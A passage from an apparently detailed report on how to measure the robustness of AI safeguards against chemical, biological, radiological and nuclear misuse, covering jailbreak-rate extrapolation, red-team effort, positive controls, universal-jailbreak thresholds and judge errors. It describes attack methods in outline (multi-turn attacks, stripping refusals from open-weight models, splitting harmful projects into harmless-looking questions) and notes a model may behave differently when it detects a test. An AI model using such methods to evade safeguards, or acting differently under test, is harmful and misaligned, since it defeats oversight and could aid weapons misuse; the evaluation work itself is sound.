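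Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts works one time in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 works one time in 1,000. That tenfold increase in prompts halves the size of log *p*, and under this model each further tenfold increase halves it again. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then work about 3% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18% of the time. A test that took one answer from each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no prompt that worked.

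Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Underestimates matter most because they make a system look safer than it is.

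A factor of ten is a generous margin, but the average error was larger, equivalent to a factor of about 50. Many of the probabilities were so small that errors of this size made little practical difference. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

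The experiments also show that even when no single query worked reliably, the chance that at least one of many queries would produce the harmful answer could be high. A developer that checked only for reliable jailbreaks would miss this risk.

The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test, and Jones and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt. Their forecasts covered sets of queries at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, although a popular model receives billions of queries a day. They expect the line to continue beyond that range but didn't test it. Fitting the line to only ten prompts also means that a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

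For CBRN safeguards, the assumption about attackers is the most serious limitation. If a universal jailbreak relies on an idea that the program writing the test queries would never produce, the scores of those queries may not reflect the risk. The method also has nothing to extrapolate from when a classifier blocks a prompt every time, because the elicitation probability is then zero. A developer could perhaps use a score for how close the classifier came to allowing the prompt, but would have to show that such scores follow a similarly regular pattern. Within its limits, the method is still a clear improvement on counting failures, especially for estimating how often ordinary users might get a harmful answer without much effort.

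### Starting from prior knowledge

What developers know before a test can reduce the number of trials they need. Suppose, for example, that an established drug causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a similar new drug has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new drug's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old drug. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this bound ignores the obvious relevance of the old drug. If doctors expected the new drug's risk to be about the same as the old one's and were 95% sure beforehand that it was below 0.75%, then after the 167 patients they should be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%.

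The improvement comes almost entirely from the starting belief. Winkler and colleagues also try several starting beliefs that statisticians regard as neutral, and the resulting 95% limits range from nearly zero to 1.8%. The choice hardly matters with plenty of data, but data with no failures can't correct for it. They conclude that analysts should choose a starting belief carefully and report the full range of uncertainty instead of relying on a single cautious bound.

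A cautious upper bound can also mislead when it is used in another calculation. One of the three statisticians had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Estimating the false-alarm rate with the rule of three gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while an estimate that drew on what experts knew about the test gave 5.3%. The rule's higher false-alarm rate made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, a developer that used an upper bound as the failure rate of its old safeguards would exaggerate the improvement from its new ones.

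Prior knowledge has to be very strong to support a claim of extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have at least a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. Testers run it for 1,000 hours and see no failures. In one example, an observer who gives the system a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after this test must have given it a 46% chance before. The observer's confidence therefore came almost entirely from what they believed before the test.

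An observer may have good reasons to be confident in a system before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini consider several, including a good record with similar products. If a development method has succeeded five times out of five, and nothing else is known about it, they would put the chance of success next time at 6 in 7. That is far too low to support claims about one-in-a-million failures, and AI safeguards have a worse record. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined, so an observer relying on past results should expect a new system to have one too.

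Multiplying the miss rates of separately tested layers can support a claim of a very low failure rate with fewer attempts, but only if the layers miss attacks independently. Software engineers once hoped to multiply failure rates in the same way for systems that run two independently written versions of a program. Experiments found that adding a second version improved reliability much less than independence would imply, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

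Multiplying the miss rates of two layers of safeguards can greatly underestimate how often both miss the same attack. Suppose that 1% of attacks are hard, and that each layer independently misses a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each layer then misses one attack in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. In fact, both layers miss the same attack one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. A developer can avoid this error by testing the layers together.

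Littlewood and Strigini later said they had never proposed a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, and complained that people often credit them with one. They say the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. At the time of their 1993 paper, British guidance for nuclear plants did set a fixed limit. It allowed designers to assume at best one failure in 10,000 demands on safety-critical software, however well the software had done in tests. Any greater safety had to come from separate protection.

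## How much skill and effort the testers must bring

Even a correct count of trials doesn't show whether the testers were capable of succeeding. A model might resist a thousand clumsy attacks even though a skilled tester could get past its refusals in an afternoon.

### Why counting prompts isn't enough

In mid-2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against several leading models. Software built 1,000 of them by combining known techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. Timm and colleagues, who ran the test, called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks.

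Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks met that standard (6.3%), compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). The expert's attacks were therefore about 12 times as likely to work on Grok as the random ones, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. Readers couldn't infer this difference from the total number of attacks FAR.AI tried (1,500).

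Attacks can also succeed more often when each prompt responds to the model's last answer than when the prompts are written in advance. The technology company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that ran over longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports that two of these models failed less often on the single prompts, even though that set was larger. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of the single prompts and 11.16% of the conversational attacks, and GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% and 24.68%.

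Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, resisted conversational attacks better than single prompts. The two tests probably expose different weaknesses, so a developer can't make up for a lack of conversational attacks by running more single prompts. Cisco's study wasn't specific to CBRN, where safeguards are often stronger, but the number of single CBRN prompts a developer runs still doesn't show how well a model resists conversational attacks.

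### What the testers have to match

To support a claim about a particular kind of attacker, testers need at least as much of everything that would help that attacker succeed.

| What testers need | What may happen if they have less of it than the attacker |
|---|---|
| Time | They stop before a slow method starts to work |
| Skill at jailbreaking | They try public tricks that the developer has already blocked |
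| Knowledge of the weapons | They can't tell a useful answer from a merely plausible one |
| Access | They miss weaknesses in settings or applications that they didn't test |
| Tools | They type by hand what an attacker would automate |
| Freedom from bans | They attack cautiously, or spend their time opening new accounts |
| Incentive | They stop at the first result that pays, or go and do something that pays better |

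Testers often need to be as good as the best person likely to publish a jailbreak, rather than the person who would build the weapon, because anyone can use a jailbreak once it is published. This applies even when the developer is mainly worried about novices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction in a draft rating system for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the system scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to deploy. The draft covers only cyber attacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

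Few people are expert in both jailbreaking and weapons, so most teams have to combine specialists in each. FAR.AI hired outside specialists to review its 180 most technical requests, while its own red-teamers checked a sample of the answers. They judged whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, but nobody assessed whether it was correct. This is adequate for comparing safeguards, but a tester deciding whether to keep developing a partly successful method needs to know whether the answers are correct.

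Access includes the settings that a user can choose. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of conversational attacks by almost 45 percentage points. A red team that tested the model only with reasoning on would have badly overestimated how well it resists attack with reasoning off.

Testers may also have advantages that an attacker would lack, such as inside information about the safeguards or accounts that the developer won't ban. If they fail despite these advantages, the result is more convincing, but if they succeed, it is less clear that a real attacker would have done the same. Extra time does little to make up for a lack of skill, but extra access can make up for some lack of time, because a tester who can see which safeguard blocked a request wastes fewer attempts.

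### Testing the testers

A red team can run a positive control, which means attacking a system that is known to be breakable. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus does the same kind of check by testing a sample known to contain the virus. If the test misses the virus in that sample, its negative results for patients cannot be trusted.

Kaur defines two probabilities that determine what a clean result is worth. The first, *q*₁, is the chance that the red team's procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system. The second, *q*₀, is the chance that it finds one in an acceptably safe system. One clean campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

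*κ* = |log₂((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))|

When *q*₁ is 0.9, a clean campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence if *q*₀ is 0.1, but only about 0.6 bits if *q*₀ is 0.85. If *q*₀ is also 0.9, the result provides no evidence, however skilled the team is. An attack success rate against unsafe systems estimates only *q*₁, so it can't distinguish these cases.

A system can count as acceptably safe even if a team would break it 85% of the time, because many developers claim only that breaking in takes a long time, and a good team will eventually succeed against most systems. Suppose a team needs 10 hours on average to break an unsafe system and 200 hours to break an acceptable one, with the same chance of success in every hour. A 23-hour campaign would then break the unsafe system 90% of the time and the acceptable one 11% of the time, which is close to Kaur's first case. If the acceptable system took 12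 hours on average, the same campaign would break it 85% of the time, as in the second case. The team is equally good in both cases, but a 10-hour system is much harder to tell apart from a 12-hour one than from a 200-hour one.

A positive control provides an estimate of *q*₁. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but that almost none report how often their procedures succeed against them. A team that breaks five out of five breakable systems has shown, at 95% confidence, only that its success rate is above 55%. Showing a rate above 90% would take 29 successes in a row. If *q*₀ is 10%, a clean campaign provides about one bit of evidence when *q*₁ is 55%, compared with 3.17 bits when *q*₁ is 90%.

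The control also has to be hard enough to break. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be a poor choice. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested, including CBRN. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked on it unchanged. Breaking DeepSeek-V4-Pro would confirm that a team's requests and grading work, but almost any team could do it. A helpful-only model has the same drawback because there are no refusals to get past.

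A better control would be an older version of the same safeguards with a weakness that took experts a day or two to find. The developer could also put a known flaw into the current version without telling the testers. Anthropic's 2026 bounties came close to the first option, since testers using much the same procedure had found serious weaknesses in an earlier generation of its classifiers.

Estimating *q*₀ is harder because nobody can be sure which systems are safe enough to use. Kaur suggests assuming a high value, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence. For example, if *q*₁ is 0.9 and the developer can argue only that *q*₀ is at most 0.5, a clean campaign provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In that case, success against the control would overstate the team's chance of finding a weakness in the real target.

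### Turning hours into a bound

Most developers don't report a positive control, but some report how many hours testers spent. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). That chance is 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*, which is the rule of three with hours in place of prompts. So 3,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak would rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 1,000 hours. Anthropic's central estimate for its 2025 bounty was 4,720 hours, which would lower the limit to about one per 1,600 hours.

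At a rate of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, someone who spent 40 hours looking would have about a 4% chance of finding one. If 100 people each did so, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them succeeded.

The same bounty rules out a success rate above about 1.6% per participant. If all participants were equally skilled and every hour equally productive, the two bounds would be the same limit in different units, because each allows about three expected successes in the whole programme.

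Skill at jailbreaking probably varies greatly between people, though. Suppose that one person in 200 could break the system in 20 hours on average and that nobody else could. There would be a 40% chance that none of the 183 participants could break it. The average rate across everyone would be one discovery per 4,000 hours, well within the bound. But a capable person would find jailbreaks at 50 times the rate that the 3,000 hours of testing supposedly ruled out.

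Giving the same people twice as long would halve the limit on the hourly rate. But if none of them were capable, they couldn't have found anything in the extra hours, and the tighter limit would be misleading. Recruiting more people, or more skilled ones, would help more. Uneven skill is less of a problem for the limit per person, which doesn't require participants to be alike. It does require them to be a fair sample of the people who might attack, and volunteers for a company's bounty are unlikely to be one.

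The chance of success also changes as people learn. In Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025, all four people who cleared every level did so in the last two of the seven days. If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. If the demonstration had ended after five days, the organisers would have reported many hours of testing in which nobody cleared every level.

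### What expert testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a jailbreak, so its results don't include testers who had no chance of succeeding. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and these reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

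The two biological jailbreaks behind AISI's 40-fold comparison also required different skills. In the 10-minute one, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, but the one that took over 7 hours had to be new. The improvement therefore kept out people who can follow published instructions but can't invent their own method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

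The 40-fold figure is imprecise because it comes from only one test of each system. If testers have a constant chance of success each hour, the second of two equally strong systems would take at least 40 times as long to break as the first in about one of every 41 comparisons. A real improvement is therefore likely, especially since the second system also required a new kind of attack. But on the same assumption, the true ratio could be anywhere from barely above 1 to more than 1,500.

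Davies reports that one model took 5 hours to jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes for others. AISI says such gaps arise because developers often add monitoring for only one subject, and because a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block. The time needed to jailbreak a model on biology is therefore weak evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear requests, and a CBRN claim needs separate figures for each subject. Even within a subject, some harmful requests got an answer without any jailbreak.

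Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some other recent models. Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, were also quick to break, because a user can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate monitors. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097). It concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much work developers put into them, so a new model's greater capability doesn't justify skipping testing.

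Seven hours per jailbreak is about 140 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, while the 2025 bounty results seemed to rule out a rate above one per 1,000 hours. The difference may not be due to skill alone, because the two tests may have covered different systems and AISI's experts often have information and account privileges that bounty participants lack. But it is a good reason not to treat an hour in one test as equal to an hour in another.

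### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's test is the most detailed public comparison of how hard different companies' safeguards are to break. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,500 of these combinations on eight requests per subject and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. They tried the rest on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half, and then on the full set of 72, where the 75% standard applied. The subjects were biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

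None of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak in any subject against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for the other two models.

Grok and Gemini in effect served as positive controls. The same attacks broke them hundreds of times, so faulty tools or useless techniques can't explain the attacks' failure against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If either of those two models had been as vulnerable to random attacks as Gemini, the chance that all 1,000 would fail would have been tiny, even allowing for the overlap between attacks. This is strong evidence that the two models resist this kind of attack better than their competitors.

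The $14,200 figure is an estimate, since nobody broke either model for that price. Timm and colleagues calculated it with the rule of three. When a search finds nothing, they assume that the expected number of successes was at most about three, and from that they work out what an attacker drawing from the same pool of attacks would spend before the first success. They give the same figure for biology on Grok and Gemini, where the search also found no universal jailbreak. The figure mainly reflects the size of the search. A larger search that found nothing would have produced a higher figure, even if the models were no stronger.

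It is also a lower limit only for someone who searches in the same way. FAR.AI left out attacks that change in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues write that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, though they cost more to run. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, has said that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Even among the fixed attacks, if none of 1,000 sampled combinations works, 0.3% of all combinations, or about 300,000, could still work. The expert's 500 attacks reflect one person's experience.

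Other assumptions make the estimate too low for most attackers. It covers only the fees for using the model and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it leaves out the cost of building tools, paying people and replacing banned accounts. The estimate also depends on how the attacker is assumed to test candidates. A universal jailbreak for chemical requests to Gemini costs $307 if the attacker screens out weak candidates cheaply, but $3,300 if the attacker tests every candidate thoroughly. The ranking of the four models stayed the same under every variation that Timm and colleagues tried, so it is more trustworthy than the prices.

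The headline prices also don't apply to biology, the subject that most worries developers, because no universal jailbreak for it was found on any of the four models. That result is weaker than the others because human reviewers found that the automated judge had missed 20 of 60 successful biological jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of biological requests would score about 60% and fall short of the 75% standard.

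*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and promises updates as new models appear. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the July result may not hold for them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers later models, including Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker showed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. The article gives no figures for this, so it neither confirms nor overturns FAR.AI's ranking, but it suggests that a short test can make these safeguards look better than they are.

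### Automated attackers

AI agents increasingly carry out the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out, and they can keep attacking for longer than people can. They also make positive controls easier to run, because a developer can erase an agent's memory between campaigns, while a person can't forget what an earlier campaign taught them. The developer can run the same agent 30 times against an old, breakable version of the safeguards and 30 times against the new one. Comparing the results would give a direct estimate of *q*₁ for that agent, but even many runs wouldn't reveal attacks that the agent never tries.

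Developers often describe these tests by the number of attempts. Suppose an agent has up to 200 attempts at each of 50 scenarios and fails every time. Because it learns from its earlier attempts, the 10,000 attempts count as at most 50 independent trials. The developer can then conclude with 95% confidence that the same agent would succeed in at most about 6% of similar scenarios. To judge whether 200 attempts are enough, the developer could look at when the agent succeeds against a positive control. If half of its successes came after the hundredth attempt, stopping at 200 was probably too early.

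A low success rate means little without the number of attempts. For example, iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests of hidden malicious instructions, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. That is a good result for 15 attacks, but a patient attacker could make thousands.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much testing a developer may now combine. For Beam, its first open-weight model, the company lists a test of adversarial robustness by Gray Swan, external red-teaming, and internal red-teaming by both people and automated systems. According to the report's summary, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and types of harm. If the failures were independent, an attacker who sent six harmful requests would have a better than even chance that Beam would neither refuse nor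 redirect at least one of them. Since anyone can download Beam, an attacker could also strip out its refusals, and failed attacks on the intact model don't measure how hard that is.

Computing power is no better than prompts as a measure of effort. When AISI tested cyber skills using two versions of the software that lets a model plan and use tools, the better version matched the other's success rate with about 13% as many tokens. The efficiency of automated jailbreakers could plausibly vary just as much, so the 200,000 hours of computation that OpenAI reported for part of its testing of Astra are hard to interpret without evidence of what its attackers can break.

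People still have to supply new ideas. Gray Swan says it has a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers and uses its public contests to spot new techniques, which then inform its benchmarks. This division of labour seems sensible, because a program can try a new idea against hundreds of requests far faster than a person can.

### What an effort statement should contain

"More than 3,000 hours of red-teaming" could describe 300 people who spent ten hours each or ten people who spent 300. An adequate statement would let a reader tell these apart and compare the testers with the attacker that the claim is about. It would give:

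- the number of people and the spread of their hours, including the longest that anyone spent;
- their record of breaking comparable systems, and who on the team could judge the technical answers;
- the exact versions and settings they attacked, what they knew about the safeguards, what feedback they got and whether they could be banned;
- the automated tools they used, with the number of attempts per scenario, the number of fresh starts and whether the attacks could adapt;
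- what they were paid for, and how complete an answer had to be to earn the money;
- the time spent on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear requests separately;
- the positive control, how many times the team attacked it, how often it succeeded and how long that took;
- the developer's estimate of how often the same team would break a system that was safe enough.

A red-team result is easier to interpret with a control, such as attacks on an older version by equally skilled teams. Suppose a developer reports that six experienced jailbreakers and two chemists, working as one team, spent 60 hours on its new safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. A reader can conclude little from this alone. Now suppose the developer adds that equally experienced teams attacked last year's version ten separate times and succeeded within 25 hours each time. The reader can then be fairly confident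 that the new version is harder to break than the old one, at least for teams like these, but still can't tell whether it would resist a team with a new idea.

Testers can publish these facts without helping an attacker. FAR.AI left the details of its successful attacks out of its public report and gave the full version to the companies concerned. The public report still included how many attacks it tried, how it chose them, what they cost and how often its automated judge was wrong.

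## Whether the test counts the right thing as failure

A skilled red team with plenty of time can still report no failures if the test's definition of failure excludes what it finds. Four people cleared every level of Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration, two of them without a method that counted as universal. If those two had been the only ones to clear every level, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even though both had answers to all eight questions.

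### Three bars for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic, OpenAI and FAR.AI all look for universal jailbreaks, but they use different thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 bounty required answers to all ten questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 requires one prompt that gets answers to all five questions. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on 75% of the requests in one subject.

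An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a tester uses one method on ten questions, and a grader scores the detail in each answer as a percentage of the detail in an unprotected model's answer. The scores are 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 65, 60, 55, 35 and 10.

| What counts as a failure of the safeguards | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer with at least half the detail | 8 such answers | Failure |
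| At least 75% of answers with half the detail | 80% | Failure |
| All ten answers with half the detail | 8 of 10 | Clean |
| All the answers on a list of five of these questions, with half the detail | Depends on the list | Clean for 196 of the 252 possible lists |
| At least 75% of answers with three quarters of the detail | 40% | Clean |

Anthropic's bounty is a real example. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions, so a threshold of seven out of ten would have changed the result from no failures to as many as nine. Anthropic would then have had to rely on its argument that the best reports had mostly exploited the grading.

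The bars also differ in how reliable a method has to be. The next table gives the chance that a method would count as universal if it worked on each request independently and with the same probability. FAR.AI's full set has 72 requests per subject, so its bar is 54.

| Chance of working on one request | All 10 | All 5 | At least 54 of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 77% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% | Almost 100% |
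| 80% | 11% | 33% | 88% |
| 70% | 3% | 17% | 21% |

A method that works 80% of the time would be very useful to an attacker, but it usually wouldn't count as a successful attack by Anthropic's standard and usually would by FAR.AI's. For the same amount of searching, finding no successful attack by FAR.AI's standard is better evidence that no such method exists. However, the searches differed in that bounty participants could adapt their attacks to the target's answers, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed.

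It is unclear which threshold is closest to what an attacker needs, because that depends on whether he can get missing answers elsewhere. One missing answer may be enough to stop a novice who relies on the model for every step of a project. But if he can find the missing answers in a textbook, eight answers out of ten are as useful to him as all ten.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates without noticing that the rates measure different things. They liken this to an obvious error in a drug trial, comparing the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on an old one.

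On their account, an attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying probability, and four choices determine which one:

- the goals, meaning the range of harmful requests that the test stands for;
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, information and resources;
- the success criterion, which defines a harmful answer;
- the aggregation rule, which turns many attempts at one request into a single success or failure.

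Two rates are comparable only if these choices match and each test measures its own probability accurately.

The aggregation rule is the easiest to overlook. Let *p* be the chance that a given request gets a harmful answer on one attempt. A test that takes one answer per request estimates the average of *p* across requests. A test that takes *K* answers, and counts the request as a success if any of them is harmful, estimates the average of

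1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

In a published comparison of two attacks on a version of Meta's Llama 2, one attack scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gap between the scores doesn't show which attack is more effective.

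They repeated part of that study on two sizes of Llama 2, using the same 100 requests. They tried 49 settings, which control things like how randomly the model picks its words, and took 49 answers to each request under each setting. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% under almost every setting, but with 49 it rose as the answers became more random.

Two extreme cases show how this can happen. If 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% however many answers the tester takes. If all 100 requests work one time in five, the success rate is 20% with one answer per request and almost 100% with 49. The researchers found that extra randomness moved the model towards the second case. It made some requests less likely to work, but it gave a small chance to many that had almost never worked, and that chance added up over 49 attempts.

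In a second experiment, they took 160 requests from a different study and gave each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The original study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, which also had about 50 attempts per request. The two teams used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

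Developers' clean results are open to the same objection. Suppose each of 100 requests has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer each time it is sent. A test that samples one answer per request will find no failures 90% of the time, while one that samples 50 answers per request will find none less than 1% of the time. A developer could report a clean result from either test as "no failures on 100 prompts".

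CBRN tests have the same problem with comparisons. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, tested ten commercial models for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security. Attack success ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model, and Claude's rate rose to 28% in its worst test. Each prompt got one answer, which two raters marked safe or unsafe. The 28% could be correct without contradicting Anthropic, which doesn't claim that Opus 4 withholds every commonly available fact. The researchers also wrote their prompts so that the answers wouldn't contain complete operational information, so "unsafe" here means considerably less than "useful for a weapon".

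Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. This exception doesn't apply to a clean result, which contains no such examples, so the value of a clean result depends entirely on what the test measured.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge catches a share *t* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is *α*, the measured rate will on average be

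*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. It could produce the 60% by catching 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagging 30% of the harmless ones.

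In one published study, a judge that applied fixed rules found Claude 3.5 Sonnet easier to break than Claude Haiku, by 40% to 24%. A second judge, based on ChatGPT, reversed the order, with 36% for Sonnet and 64% for Haiku. In another published case, a judge that searched for set phrases gave one jailbreak a success rate of zero against every model, while a different judge put it as high as 43%.

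A judge that misses failures at random raises a zero-failure bound only a little. If it misses 20% of them, the probability of recording a failure in each trial falls from *p*, the true failure rate, to 0.8*p*, so the upper bound on *p* becomes about 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. For 1,000 trials with no recorded failures, the bound rises from 0.30% to 0.37%. The developer can restore the original bound by running 25% more trials.

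But the developer has to know that the miss rate is 20%. If it checked the judge on 50 answers known to be harmful and the judge missed ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 34%, which would raise the bound to about 0.45%. Misses are also unlikely to be random. The judge might miss every harmful answer written in a certain style, and running more trials would not reveal this.

Grading errors do much more damage when the bar requires many answers at once. Suppose a tester has found a method that answers all ten questions, and the judge independently misses 20% of harmful answers. The judge will credit all ten only 11% of the time (0.8 to the power 10), so nearly nine in ten such universal jailbreaks would go unrecorded on first submission. Under FAR.AI's bar, the same judge would record this method 88% of the time. Retries and human review reduce the risk, and Anthropic's check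 on its 2025 demonstration suggests that grading errors changed few outcomes there.

A test can also overcount failures when an answer is fluent but wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some attacks make the model produce nonsense, which common judges then score as a success. Comparing answers with those of an unprotected model doesn't fully solve this, since the unprotected model may be wrong too. Whether a wrong answer should count as a failure depends on the claim being tested. If a model tried in earnest to help but got the chemistry wrong, its answer is evidence against the claim that it refuses, but much weaker evidence that it is dangerous.

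The way developers deal with false alarms can produce a clean result, even though the false alarms themselves can't. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 safe trials, so somebody has to read the flagged answers and throw out the mistakes. If nobody reads the unflagged answers, this review can only lower the number of failures. Reading a random sample of the answers the judge passed partly fixes this, but the sample will seldom include very rare failures.

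### Refusal and harm

Even a judge that identifies refusals perfectly might measure the wrong thing. An attacker can split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless, and a judge that scores each answer separately will find nothing wrong. Conversely, if a model explains standard textbook material in response to a prompt that mentions a weapon, a strict judge will record a failure even though the answer gave nobody any new ability.

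The line between acceptable and harmful answers is particularly hard to draw in biology, because the same explanation may help a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes a dispute over where that line falls. Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies said that several had given them detailed and alarming help. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot gave him answers to questions he hadn't thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm.

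The experts and the companies could be looking at the same transcripts, but the experts count detailed, organised help as a failure, while the companies count only help that makes an attack more likely. The companies' defence is weaker than it sounds, because a person who doesn't know which public facts matter may gain a lot from having them selected and put in order. To measure that gain, somebody has to find out what similar people can do without the model, which the transcripts can't show.

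Red-teaming seldom tests whether a user could act on the harmful content a model produces. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that exercises end as soon as such content appears. They propose giving the same task to people with ordinary tools such as web search, to the model alone, and to people working with the model. They then divide the performance of people with the model by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means the model made people five times as good at the task. The original figures should appear beside the ratio, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give 5.

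In a similar study published by Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for invented attack scenarios. Some had only the internet, some had a pre-release model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

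The team defined "material uplift" in advance. At least one score had to improve by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both when people started from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. Specialists separately rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological, 26% of nuclear and 19% of biological. All four figures exceeded the 10% threshold for these ratings, but only the radiological domain showed material uplift.

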